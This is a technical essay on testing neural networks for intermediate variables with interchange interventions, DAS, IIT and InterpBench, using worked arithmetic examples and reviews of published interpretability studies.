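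The target for S, S′·z, and the target for x, (x′ + y)·z, are each already a product of two linear forms, and stored numbers can meet either target. The product-first network passes the test for x·z because its output is a sum of two products, x·z₁ + y·z₂, and its two copies of z can take different values.

For this reason, linear tests are better at showing whether a network computes a product than whether it computes a sum. A linear swap or probe can build a sum from inputs that the network has merely stored, but it cannot build a product, because no weighted sum of x, y and z equals x·z. In the product-first layer, for example, adding the four units and halving the result gives exactly x + y, so a linear probe for x + y would be perfect even though the network does not use x + y as a step.

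The proof assumes that the swap is linear and that the later layers still multiply correctly when a swap gives them numbers that no digit would produce. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map removes the restriction for networks whose layers keep different inputs distinct, a condition that the sum-first network violates. Swaps of whole units don't produce such unusual numbers, since each unit still holds an ordinary digit. With the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the eight possible combinations of whole-unit swaps can give only 9, 18, 27, 36 or 54, not 30.

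A pass for x·z still does not show that the layer contains a finished product, because the units a, b, c and d receive only sums and differences of inputs, and the network multiplies at the next step. But the pass does rule out the sum-first route for the rest of the network. When the copies of z differ, the later steps compute x·z₁ + y·z₂, which cannot be produced by multiplying one linear sum by another.

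### One step later

The outcome also depends on whether the experimenter intervenes before or after the squaring. After squaring, the sum-first layer holds u² and v², which are (36, 0) on the base and (225, 9) on the source. The direction (1, 1)/√2 carried S before the squaring but no longer affects the output. Swapping along it changes the layer to (135, 99), and the output is still 9. Swapping along (1, −1)/√2 gives (126, −90) and an output of 54, which is the source's output.

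No other direction helps. The output unit only adds and subtracts the squares, so after a linear swap the output is a term f(z) from the base plus a term g(S′) from the source. The target S′·z cannot be written as such a sum, even when z and S′ are each limited to 1 or 2. The test requires f(1) + g(1) = 1 and f(2) + g(2) = 4, so the four terms must add up to 5. It also requires f(1) + g(2) = 2 and f(2) + g(1) = 2, so the same four terms must add up to 4, which is a contradiction.

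The test for S therefore passes in both networks before the squaring and fails in both after it, so it doesn't distinguish them at either point. A failure after the squaring is especially misleading in the sum-first network, because that network uses S, which is available one step earlier.

The test for x·z gives the right result at both points. Its target is x′·z′ from the source plus y·z from the base, which a linear swap can produce after the squaring. In the product-first network, replacing a² and b² gives (100, 4, 25, 1) and an output of 30. Swapping along the single direction (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 is also enough at this stage, giving (58, −38, 25, 1) and the same output.

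Before the squaring, one direction is not enough to capture x·z. If the base is (0, 0, 0), the whole layer is zero, and a swap along a single direction sets it to a multiple of that direction. The output is then a constant times the square of a linear form. The target is x′·z′, which is zero whenever either digit is zero. A squared linear form can be zero in all those cases only if it ignores both digits, and then it cannot give the product when neither is zero. A one-dimensional DAS search would therefore fail to find x·z in this layer, although a two-dimensional search could find it perfectly.

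### Choosing the test pairs

Multiplication makes some pairs of inputs uninformative in a way that addition doesn't. If the base has z = 0, the answer is 0 whatever the partial sum is, so every site that leaves z alone passes. With digits from 0 to 9, this happens in a tenth of all pairs. Among the rest, an inert site is still right when the two partial sums are equal, which adds the 6.7% floor familiar from addition. Its total score is

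0.1 + 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.1603,

or 16.03%, more than twice the floor for x + y + z.

Other wrong sites also score higher than in the addition task. A site that carries only x passes the test for S when z = 0 or when base and source have the same y, so its score rises from 10% to 19%. In the x test, an inert site also gets 19%. The best possible swap in the sum-first network reaches only 22.0% on that test, so a score of 20% would be almost uninformative. If z is drawn from 1 to 9 instead, the inert site gets 10% and the best swap gets 13.3%.

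The experimenter can remove both kinds of uninformative pair before measuring S. Of the million ordered pairs, 100,000 have a base with z = 0, and another 60,300 have a base with nonzero z and equal partial sums. An inert site scores zero on the remaining 839,700 pairs, as it does in the addition task after the same kind of filtering. A site that carries only x still scores 9.6%, because it gives the correct output whenever y stays the same and x changes.

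Which pairs to filter out depends on the variable being tested. For x·z, the uninformative pairs are those with x′·z′ = x·z, which make up 5.7% of the total. A set chosen to test S may still contain many of these pairs. Conversely, a base with z = 0 can be useful in the x·z test because the target becomes x′·z′, so a site that left the answer at 0 would usually fail.

The worked example has a flaw of its own. With (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), replacing x, y or z alone gives 18 in each case, so we cannot tell from an output of 18 which of the three the site carries. The base (2, 3, 4) and source (6, 1, 7) avoid this problem because all eight relevant outputs differ. The network outputs 20 on the base and 49 on the source, and the target outputs after a swap are 36 for x, 12 for y, 35 for z, 28 for x + y, 54 for x·z and 15 for y·z. In the product-first network, the swaps for x, x + y and x·z give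 the target values of 36, 28 and 54 on this pair.

### The nearest published cases

No published study appears to have trained a small network on (x + y)·z and tested it for both routes. In the closest match, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer version of GPT-2 to compute a² − b² modulo 113. This equals (a + b)·(a − b) modulo 113, by the same identity that lets squaring units multiply. The network could therefore square the inputs and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference.

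Lepori and colleagues tested the variables of both routes with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. After the attention block, where the transformer combines information from different positions in its input, the scores were 98% for a², 99% for −b², and 1% for a + b and a − b. High scores for a² and −b² alone would not have ruled out the possibility that the network merely stored a and b. If a layer stored them as plain numbers, all four variables would pass, including a + b and a − b, by the same half-and-half swap that moves S in the product-first network.

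But this network learns a separate vector for each input value from 0 to 112 instead of taking plain numbers, and these vectors need not lie on a line. A layer could therefore store a and b, pass the test for a² when someone swaps the whole stored a, and still fail the test for a + b. Lepori and colleagues ran another test that addresses this possibility. Every nonzero square has two roots modulo 113. For example, 2 and 111 both give 4. They selected a subset of the attention block's weights and gave a classifier one example output for each value of a². If the block only recorded which number it had received, the classifier would classify about half of the inputs correctly. It classified 99% correctly on held-out data. They had trained the selection to group inputs with equal squares, so part of that score may come from the selection itself. However, the same training found nothing usable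 for a + b, so it does not produce such groups for every variable.

They also retrained the network on new tasks. It learned a² faster than a network starting from random weights, but a + b more slowly. Together these results make a good case that the network squares first. After the network's second block, Boundless DAS scored only 2% for all four variables. The squaring networks suggest caution about such a result, because once later steps have merged the variables into an answer, a swap can fail for a variable that the network computed and used.

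Two further studies deal with sums and products but rely mainly on reading values from activations. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts missing values in tables, on data generated by a·b + c. A linear probe recovers a·b well in the middle layers and less well in later ones. Recovering a product is better evidence than recovering a sum, because a linear probe could compute a sum from stored copies of the inputs but not a product. The model could still have stored the inputs in some nonlinear form from which the product is easy to read. The probe also does not show that the model's answer depends on the value it reads.

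In the other study, *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's LLaMA 3.2-3B problems of exactly this form, (a + b)·c, along with other arrangements of two operations. They used operands from 1 to 9, which avoids the problem with zeros, and studied only the 4,401 of 8,547 problems that the model answered correctly. They used the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model would output from there. The expected intermediate result was the top candidate in 63.6% of cases.

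They also report that a linear probe can read the intermediate result after the first layer. For problems that begin with a sum, this is weak evidence that the model has computed the sum, because a probe could also read it from a layer that only stores a and b. The logit lens result is stronger, since the model must have combined the operands to favour the token for their sum. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also switched off attention layers and exchanged parts of the representations of "+" and "×", which changed the model's answers. But they did not replace a + b with its value from another problem or test for a·c and b·c, so the product-first route remains untested in this model.

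## Networks trained to store a chosen variable in a chosen place

Interchange intervention training (IIT) lets an experimenter choose where a trained network stores the partial sum. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Unlike DAS, IIT fixes the site and trains the weights.

### One training step on (x + y)·z

Take a network with three hidden units, p, q and r, and the output (p + r)·q. Unit q holds z. The other two receive x and y through four trainable weights:

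p = p₁x + p₂y and r = r₁x + r₂y.

At the start p₁ and r₂ are 1 and the other two weights are 0, so p holds x and r holds y. The network answers every question correctly, but neither unit holds the partial sum. To make p hold it, the experimenter minimises

L = Σ [N(b) − (x + y)·z]² + Σ [N(b; p ← s) − (x′ + y′)·z]².

The first sum runs over single inputs and is the ordinary training loss on the answers. The second runs over pairs of inputs, a base b = (x, y, z) and a source s = (x′, y′, z′), and compares the network with the sum-first algorithm after matching swaps in both.

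Let the base be (2, 3, 4) and the source (6, 1, 7). The algorithm's target is (6 + 1)·4 = 28. In the network, p takes its source value of 6 while r keeps its base value of 3, so the output is (6 + 3)·4 = 36. The error is 8 and the squared error is 64.

Gradient descent now propagates the error back through both runs. The weights of p change according to the source digits, because p's value came from the source run, and the weights of r change according to the base digits. The slope for each weight is 2 · 8 · 4 times the digit it multiplies, which gives 384 for p₁, 64 for p₂, 128 for r₁ and 192 for r₂. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the four weights become 0.9616, −0.0064, −0.0128 and 0.9808. The same swap then gives 34.72, which is closer to 28.

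The step lowers the network's ordinary answer for the base from 20 to 19.28, an error that the first part of the loss has to correct later. It also lowers the weight p₂, which needs to rise to 1. Averaging over all million pairs of digit inputs solves both problems. The slopes for p₁ and r₁ are then zero, while those for p₂ and r₂ are −470.25 and +470.25. A step with the same learning rate raises p₂ to 0.047 and lowers r₂ to 0.953, so y starts to move from r to p while the ordinary answers stay correct. Repeated steps lead to p = x + y and r = 0.

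The result depends on how narrow the site is. Stored inputs pass the test for S, so if the experimenter had chosen p and r together as the site for S, the starting network would already have had zero loss. Training would then have changed nothing. IIT forces the addition to happen by the chosen point only if the site is too small to hold separate copies of x and y.

### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues presented IIT as a way to build known structure into a network, and they tested whether this also helped on unfamiliar inputs. In their first task, a network sees four handwritten digits, one of which indicates which of the other three to report. The test images showed digits in positions where they had never appeared in training. A network with ordinary training got 0% of these right and had an IIA of 20.6%, while a network trained with IIT got 93.9% right and had an IIA of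 94.9%.

The second task was to turn a written command into moves on a grid. IIT raised the share of exactly correct answers from 42% to 66% for unfamiliar combinations involving size, but only 0.26% of answers were correct when the target lay in a new direction. In the third task, BERT classified how two sentences are related, and IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the site was in layer 6 or later. Training on extra examples built from the same algorithm also gave near-perfect accuracy, but IIA stayed very low, which means BERT learned the function without the intended mechanism.

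### Units outside the chosen site

IIT never swaps units that match no variable of the algorithm, so those units can still affect the output, a weakness that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *InterpBench*.

Suppose that after training p = x + y, but the network also has two units, u and v, that both hold y, and its output is (p + u − v)·q. These two units cancel on ordinary inputs and when we swap p or q, so the loss is zero. But if we swap u alone between the two example inputs, the output becomes (5 + 1 − 3)·4 = 12 instead of 20.

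This network still satisfies the definition of constructive abstraction, because u and v belong to the leftover group. Gupta and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee, that only the chosen units matter. A benchmark needs this guarantee because otherwise a method that correctly identified u's influence and reported u as part of the computation would lose marks.

Their *strict* version of IIT adds a third term to the loss:

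Σ [N(b; u ← s) − (x + y)·z]²,

with u standing for any unit outside the chosen sites. The target is the ordinary answer, because swapping such a unit should change nothing. On the example pair the penalty is (12 − 20)² = 64. It disappears for all pairs only when neither u nor v carries y.

Training that swaps only one outside unit at a time can still miss an effect. Suppose the output includes the term (u₁ − u₂)(u₃ − u₄), where all four units hold y. Any single swap leaves one bracket at zero, so the term adds nothing. Swapping u₁ and u₃ together on the example pair adds (1 − 3)² = 4 to the answer. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that networks might learn backup behaviour of this kind, and changed the training so that each outside component has a 50% chance of being swapped. With four such units,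 a quarter of the random selections would expose the hidden term.

Even the strict loss does not penalize constant contributions. If a unit always holds 7 and a later step subtracts 7, swapping the unit's value between inputs has no effect, but setting it to zero makes the answer wrong.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known *circuits*. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. The algorithms for 85 of the transformers come from Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. They matched each working part of the compiled transformer to an attention head or a feed-forward block in a new transformer, then trained the new one from scratch. The remaining network follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence.

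Some of the tasks are arithmetic, such as adding the last two digits of a number or multiplying each number by two and subtracting its position. But the known variables occupy whole heads or blocks. Gupta and colleagues leave subspace-level training, which would suit a test of DAS, to future work.

The 16 main networks were trained until both interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and a strict counterpart reached 100% on validation data. The strict measure is how often the output stays the same when a component outside the chosen place is swapped. In a further check, swapping an outside component changed at most 9% of outputs in any of the 16 networks, and the figure rounded to zero in twelve of them. Networks trained with plain interchange intervention training (IIT) often had outside components with large effects.

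Setting components to zero gave different results. In one network, which compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a single component outside the circuit could change every output. The mechanism of these networks is therefore known for the interventions used in training, which are swaps between real inputs, but is less certain for other interventions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

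### What the 2026 studies measured

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used InterpBench to test a new method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a linear regression that favours few connections. It never intervenes on the network, so it measures association, as a probe does.

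Yin and colleagues compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP) and a variant, EAP-ig. EAP uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from another input, and EAP-ig uses integrated gradients. They counted the differences between each method's list of connections and the known circuit, and averaged the counts over three trials. The figures below cover the 16 main networks. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from their per-network results.

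| Method | Missed connections per network | Spurious connections per network | Missed as share of errors | Share of all true connections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso (linear) | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% | 57% |
| EAP-ig | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% | 50% |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% | 67% |
| An empty list | 3.31 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Omissions made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, which doesn't mean that it missed 81% of the connections. This share depends partly on how many connections a method is set to keep, and CircuitLasso's regression penalises every connection it adds.

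The bottom row gives the score of a method that returns nothing, the equivalent of an inert site's score. The 16 circuits have only 53 connections in total, so such a method would make 3.31 errors per network. EAP made 3.08. CircuitLasso and EAP-ig did better, with 2.34 and 2.19, but still missed about half of the connections. The results support Yin and colleagues' claim that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig at a third of the running time, but they don't show that either method reliably recovers a circuit.

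Nine of the 16 circuits have just two connections, one from the input to a component and one from that component to the output. EAP-ig found exactly one of the two in each of the nine. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the public networks in 2024 and concluded that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the main cases the most robust. Those five contain 29 of the 53 connections, and the results there are similar, with CircuitLasso missing 53% and EAP-ig 46%.

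Yin and colleagues argue that spurious connections are usually more of a problem than missing ones, but that depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a network computes x + y could take a missing connection as evidence that it doesn't.

Researchers can also use InterpBench to test the scores they rely on when the circuit is unknown. One such score, faithfulness, measures how well a network does its task when only the proposed circuit works normally. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task. The circuit with worse performance on held-out inputs had the better faithfulness score in 2.5% of comparisons for EAP-ig and 16.2% for a method that learns which connections to keep. For ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, the rate was 8.4% when the disabled parts received values from other inputs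 and 51.9% when they were set to zero.

### Whether a tidy network is too easy to read

A network that must keep each variable in its own component may be easier to analyse than one trained only on the task. Gupta and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that their networks are realistic. For one task, they compared the distribution of weights in a feed-forward block with that of an ordinarily trained transformer. The divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the Tracr network. They also ran ACDC on the networks, disabled everything it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across ACDC's settings, the accuracies of strictly trained networks correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks.

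Neither check provides much evidence about how the networks arrange their variables. Shuffling the weights within a block would destroy the computation but leave the weight distribution unchanged. The correlation shows that the networks degrade in similar ways, but they could still arrange their variables differently.

A comparison in the appendix supports the objection more directly. In the InterpBench network for completing sentences with names, swapping a component of the circuit changed between 48% and 100% of outputs, and swapping any other component changed almost none. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the circuit that researchers had identified by hand changed 2.8% of outputs on average, and swapping a component outside it changed 0.9%. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Errors in identifying the circuit may explain part of the difference,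 but GPT-2 small also seems to distribute the task across many components that can replace one another.

Gupta and colleagues respond that a method that fails on these simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. This is plausible, but they also found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. They suggest the small gradients could explain why plain EAP did poorly in their tests, where ACDC and EAP-ig did best. A gradient-based method might therefore fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks. DAS also relies on gradients and could face the same difficulty.

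To make the layout less tidy, one can fix the matrix R at random and train the weights so that a distributed interchange intervention along R changes only S. As with the rotated sum, a unit-by-unit search would then fail to find S, but DAS would still find it.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried a harder arrangement, in which several circuits pass through the same feed-forward blocks. They trained single transformers on combinations of tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters, with a marker at the start of each input to identify the task. They hoped that individual units would respond to unrelated things, as units in language models often do, but they ran out of time to check. They had planned to use the networks to test sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features, but they foresaw that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected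 variables, the cause could be either the autoencoder or the training that was supposed to put the variables there.

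## GPT-2 small fine-tuned to add three numbers

In the hand-built networks and those trained with IIT, a person decided where the partial sum would go. Pîslar and colleagues did not control this in their main test case. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers without error, then used DAS to search it for partial sums. No partial sum fitted well in the middle layers, so they proposed describing the network with several algorithms, each covering some of the inputs.

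### The task and the search

The prompt has the form "X + Y + Z =", where each number is an integer from 1 to 10. There are 1,000 possible inputs, with sums from 3 to 30. The model uses a classifier to pick the sum instead of predicting the next word.

Fine-tuning used 2,560 examples, which is more than the number of possible inputs. If Pîslar and colleagues drew the examples at random, about 92% of all possible inputs appeared in training at least once. The network could therefore have achieved its perfect score by memorising many of the answers, which would not require it to compute any partial sum.

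They tested seven hypotheses. Each is an algorithm with a single intermediate variable P:

- P is one input (x, y or z), and the output adds the other two to it.
- P is one partial sum (x + y, x + z or y + z), and the output adds the remaining number.
- P is the total x + y + z, and the output copies it.

DAS searched the residual stream, the vector of 768 numbers per token that each layer reads and updates. It looked for a matching subspace of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions after each of the 12 layers, which makes 36 searches per hypothesis. An intervention could cover all six tokens of the prompt. Each search trained on 256,000 base and source pairs. For x and for the total, Pîslar and colleagues also tried subspaces of 4 to 32 dimensions.

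The paper's example training pair has the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7). With x + y taken from the source and z from the base, the target is 12 + 8 = 20. The paper gives 19 because it miscalculates 3 + 9 as 11. Even with the correct target, the pair is a weak test, since a site that carried y + z would also give 4 + 16 = 20.

### What the layers hold

In layers 0 to 4, DAS could locate the individual inputs. In layer 11, the last layer, it could locate only the total. In the layers between, the three partial sums had middling scores, and x + y scored highest.

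The single-input results support part of a timeline in which the network stores the numbers, adds the first two and then adds the third. As long as x can be swapped on its own, the network has not yet merged it irreversibly with y, and by layer 11 it has. The x + y results are much weaker evidence about the early layers, because a layer that stores x and y separately also passes the test for x + y.

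At the position of the first number, the network receives one of ten vectors, which differ from one another along at most nine directions. The same is true at the second position, so 18 directions are enough to replace both numbers, and a 64-dimensional subspace spanning both positions is more than large enough to contain them. A perfect swap for x + y therefore exists before the first layer, when the network has added nothing. A high score for x + y in the early layers would not show that the network had added the numbers, and a low score there would mean that the search had missed an available swap.

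The total passes at every layer for a similar reason. Its target is always the source's own answer, so swapping a site that carries everything relevant to the answer will produce that target. Before the first layer, 27 directions carry everything that differs between two inputs, so swapping them turns the base run into the source run. Later layers may need more directions, but the same principle applies. Pîslar and colleagues call the hypothesis that uses the total the *trivial model*, which is always accurate but doesn't explain how the network reaches the sum.

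That leaves the middle layers, where every hypothesis except the trivial one is only partly right.

### What an accuracy of 70% could mean

Suppose x + y has an IIA of 70% at some layer. A site with no influence would score 6.7%, so the search has found a site with some influence. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether such a result is mostly a success or whether the algorithm could still be a completely misleading account of the network. The IIA alone isn't enough to tell, because very different networks can produce the same score.

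The network may use x + y on 837 of the 1,000 inputs and do something else on the rest. If a swap works only when both inputs are among the 837, the IIA is 0.837² ≈ 70%.

Another possibility is that each swap fails at random with a probability of 30%. In that case, no group of inputs would stand out, and the largest set in which every swap works in both directions would contain only about 15 inputs.

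There is a third possibility, in which the network treats all inputs alike. Let the site carry x + y + 0.12z, let the rest of the layer supply the other 0.88z, and let the network round its answer to the nearest whole number. Ordinary sums come out right. After a swap, the output before rounding is

x′ + y′ + z + 0.12(z′ − z),

which rounds to the target if z and z′ differ by at most 4. For two random numbers from 1 to 10 this happens 70% of the time.

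The first network switches between methods, the second is noisy, and the third has a site that also contains a little of z. Averaging over all pairs hides these differences, but recording which pairs failed would help reveal them.

Part of a DAS score may also not reflect what the network itself does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned subspaces with swaps of the whole state on grammar tasks in four language models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 58% and 71% of the subspaces' summed effect went beyond what whole-state swaps achieved in their best context. The models and tasks differ from those in this section, but the result is a reason not to treat a middling score as a lower bound on what the network does.

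### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues favour the first reading. They conclude that each layer represents different quantities for different inputs, and they build this into the algorithm with a *combined causal model*, which divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own intermediate variable. For a given input, the model sets the other groups' variables to a null value.

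In their example, the value of x decides:

| Inputs | Active variable | Output | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 1 to 3 | P = x + y | P + z | 30% |
| x from 4 to 6 | P = y + z | x + P | 30% |
| x from 7 to 10 | P = x + y + z | P | 40% |

For the input (2, 5, 9), this model first computes 7 and then 16. For (5, 5, 9), it computes 14 and then 19, and for (8, 5, 9), it computes 22 directly.

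A combined model has a *faithfulness*, which is its IIA, and a *strength*, which is the share of inputs it does not assign to the trivial model (60% in the example). Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength, while using x + y for every input gives full strength and faithfulness equal to the IIA of the x + y site.

The groups in the actual experiments come from the swaps, not from a rule such as "x is at most 3". For each hypothesis, Pîslar and colleagues build an *evaluation graph* with one node for each of the 1,000 inputs. Two inputs can be swapped in two directions, since either can serve as the base. The edge between them has weight 1 if both swaps give the algorithm's answer, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. For any set of n inputs, the IIA is the average edge weight,

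IIA = 2 · Σ w(i, j) / (n(n − 1)).

A hypothesis that fits perfectly has weight 1 on all 499,500 edges.

A greedy procedure then forms the groups, using a faithfulness threshold λ set by the experimenter. For each hypothesis, the procedure ranks the inputs by how well their swaps work overall and adds them to a group in that order, as long as the average edge weight stays at or above λ. It assigns the largest group to its hypothesis, removes those inputs, and repeats the search on what is left until it can't add inputs to any remaining hypothesis. It assigns the rest to the trivial model.

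The 2021 study of BERT used an earlier form of this idea, looking for the largest set of inputs in which all swaps worked. Pîslar and colleagues consider that requirement too rigid, because one failed swap is enough to break up a set. The threshold λ is meant to relax it.

### Strength against faithfulness at layer 7

They applied the procedure to layer 7 with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, the models that combined y with x + y, z with y + z, and z with x + z each covered more inputs than their components did alone. The combination of all the hypotheses was the strongest overall. At 0.8, a single algorithm could cover as many inputs as a combination.

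A repeat of the experiment used a logic task with 64 inputs of the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)), where X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates its argument or leaves it unchanged. GPT-2 small again learned the task perfectly. It could work from the inside out, or it could apply the outer negation first using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (X and Y)" into "not X or not Y".

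At layer 10, X and X′ = OP₂(X) each covered at most 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while their combination covered 75%. Combining OP₂ with V = OP₁(OP₂(X)), which belongs to the De Morgan route, covered 88%, though each alone covered less than 50%. At a threshold of 0.8, all the models covered every input.

### Does the partition describe the network?

Some of this gain is guaranteed. The procedure keeps inputs whose swaps succeed and sets aside those whose swaps fail, so faithfulness on the remaining inputs has to rise. In the paper's worked example, which has eight inputs, one hypothesis starts with an IIA of 8/28, or 29%. With λ at 0.4, the procedure keeps five inputs and the IIA rises to 45%, although the network and the site are unchanged. The procedure can't assign any of the other three inputs to the second hypothesis.

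Selection by itself can produce strength, even at a site that carries no partial sum. Suppose a site at layer 7 carries only the finished total. It passes the test for x + y whenever base and source have the same z, so all swaps for x + y succeed within the group of 100 inputs with z = 1. Of the remaining 900 inputs, the 90 with y = 1 form such a group for x + z, and of the 810 still left, the 81 with x = 1 form one for y + z. The combined model has perfect faithfulness and a strength of 27.1%. If we add the three single-input hypotheses, a partition can cover 463 inputs, or 46%.

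The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* illustrates the difficulty with an example in which one of two inputs clearly drives the output and the other is irrelevant. If we only consider cases in which the two inputs are equal, swaps between those cases no longer show which one matters. Holding z fixed causes the same problem for the adding network, because x + y and x + y + z then differ only by a constant. Restricting the inputs can thus make a wrong algorithm pass, and the greedy procedure searches for restrictions under which an algorithm passes.

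For the logic task, we can compare the published results with an inert site, one that has no influence on the output. In half of the 64 inputs, the second operand determines the answer by itself, as "false" does in an "and". Replacing X doesn't change the output there, so an inert site passes the test for X on all swaps among those 32 inputs. In the other 32 inputs X′ matters, but it has the same value in 16 of them. Swaps among those 16 don't change it, so an inert site passes there too.

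| Hypotheses | Reported strength at 100% faithfulness | Strength of inert sites |
|---|---|---|
| X or X′ alone | at most 50% | 50% |
| X combined with X′ | 75% | 75% |
| OP₂ combined with V | 88% | 75% |

If the procedure uses each hypothesis once, sites with no influence would produce exactly the same rise from 50% to 75%, so the rise isn't evidence that the network treats some inputs through X and others through X′. Such sites can't reach 88%. Over all pairs, a site with no influence has an IIA of about 75% for X, because replacing X changes the answer in only a quarter of cases. The 0.8 threshold is only slightly above that.

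This shows that strength, like IIA, needs a baseline. It does not show that the sites at layers 7 and 10 had no effect. The published comparison is between combined and single models, both of which benefit from selection.

A combined model also makes fewer predictions than its strength suggests. In the example that divides inputs by x, the variable x + y has a null value for every input with x above 3. When such an input is the source, the model has no number to put into the sum, so it makes no prediction. The two groups with partial sums contain 300 inputs each, so swaps within them account for 2 × 300² = 180,000 of the million ordered pairs. A strength of 60% therefore rests on 18% of the possible swaps. Swaps across the boundary are left out, although they would test whether the network really changes its method there.

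In the network with the contaminated site, swaps fail only when the values of z are more than 4 apart. With λ at 1, the procedure would collect 500 inputs from five neighbouring values of z, such as 3 to 7, and assign them to x + y. The network adds in the same way on all 1,000 inputs, so this partition is misleading, even though it has perfect faithfulness, covers half of the inputs and follows a simple rule. It is useful as evidence that the site carries some of z.

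The partitions also lack an independent check. Pîslar and colleagues fit the rotations on up to a quarter of the possible pairs, and the evaluation graph covers every pair, including those used for fitting. They use the same swaps to form the groups and to score their faithfulness. Testing whether a partition describes the network would require predicting the group of an input that was not used to form it.

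### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add that step in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They also treat the partition as a diagnosis of what is wrong with a hypothesis, whereas Pîslar and colleagues treat it as a better hypothesis.

They first discard inputs that the model answers wrongly, so that a failed swap can't be due to the model's ordinary mistakes. They then find a site, with DAS or another method, and run swaps between all pairs of inputs in a sample. Two inputs are connected only if the swap succeeds in both directions. A greedy search, started from each of the ten best-connected inputs, looks for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They call these groups *buckets*. Finally, they train a classifier to predict the bucket of unseen inputs from labelled properties of the input or from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

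None of their tasks is arithmetic, but one is close to the logic task above. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃,

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ each state whether two particular tokens are equal or different. At one site in layer 7, the hypothesis that the site carries the final answer o₅ had an IIA of about 78%. The swaps divided the inputs into two buckets. In the first, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so that the answer was simply o₃. In the second, "o₁ and o₂" was always true.

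Li and colleagues infer that the site tracks o₃ and that "o₁ and o₂" is a missing variable, which they call o₄. A short calculation supports them. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each is true half of the time, a site that carries only o₃ should pass the test for o₅ in 81% of pairs, while an inert site should pass in 53%. The measured rate was 78%, close to the rate expected for a site that carries only o₃. The site had a middling score for o₅ because it carried o₃ on every input, and the buckets helped to identify o₃.

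They then repeated the procedure for o₄, which DAS found almost perfectly at another site in layer 7 and less well at an earlier site in layer 5. The buckets at the earlier site separated inputs by o₁, so in two rounds they had worked back from the output to the algorithm's parts.

They conclude that the model uses this algorithm and not the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". This goes somewhat further than the tests they describe, because their maps of DAS scores cover o₁ to o₄ but not the two "or" variables of the other algorithm. As with (x + y)·z, a pass for one algorithm is much stronger evidence when the other fails.

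The high scores within buckets need the same caution as before. In the second bucket of the logic task, o₄ is true, so the answer is true for every input and every swap succeeds, whatever the site encodes. The evidence for o₃ comes from the first bucket and from the failed swaps between the two buckets.

This problem is more serious in Li and colleagues' experiment on factual recall. They used a version of DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to find a subspace for the language spoken in a city, trained so that swapping it would not change other facts, such as the continent. On held-out pairs, its IIA was only 14.3%. The procedure found one bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the subspace separates a few major languages, but a subspace with no effect would produce the same buckets, because swapping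 one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer at "English".

As a partial safeguard, Geiger and colleagues required in 2021 that their largest set contain at least one pair of inputs with different ordinary answers. The English bucket and the second logic bucket would fail that requirement, but the group with z = 1 in the adding network would pass because its sums differ. Dropping every pair in which the target equals the base's ordinary answer removes inert sites more thoroughly, but it would not expose the site that carries the total either. Exposing that site requires examining swaps between inputs with different values of z.

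The third experiment gives the best evidence that a hypothesis holds on part of the input space. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model from Google, reads ten statements about who fills which container with which liquid, then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of all pairs were connected. The inputs in the main bucket were mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the remaining inputs were mostly questions about the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by examining each position separately.

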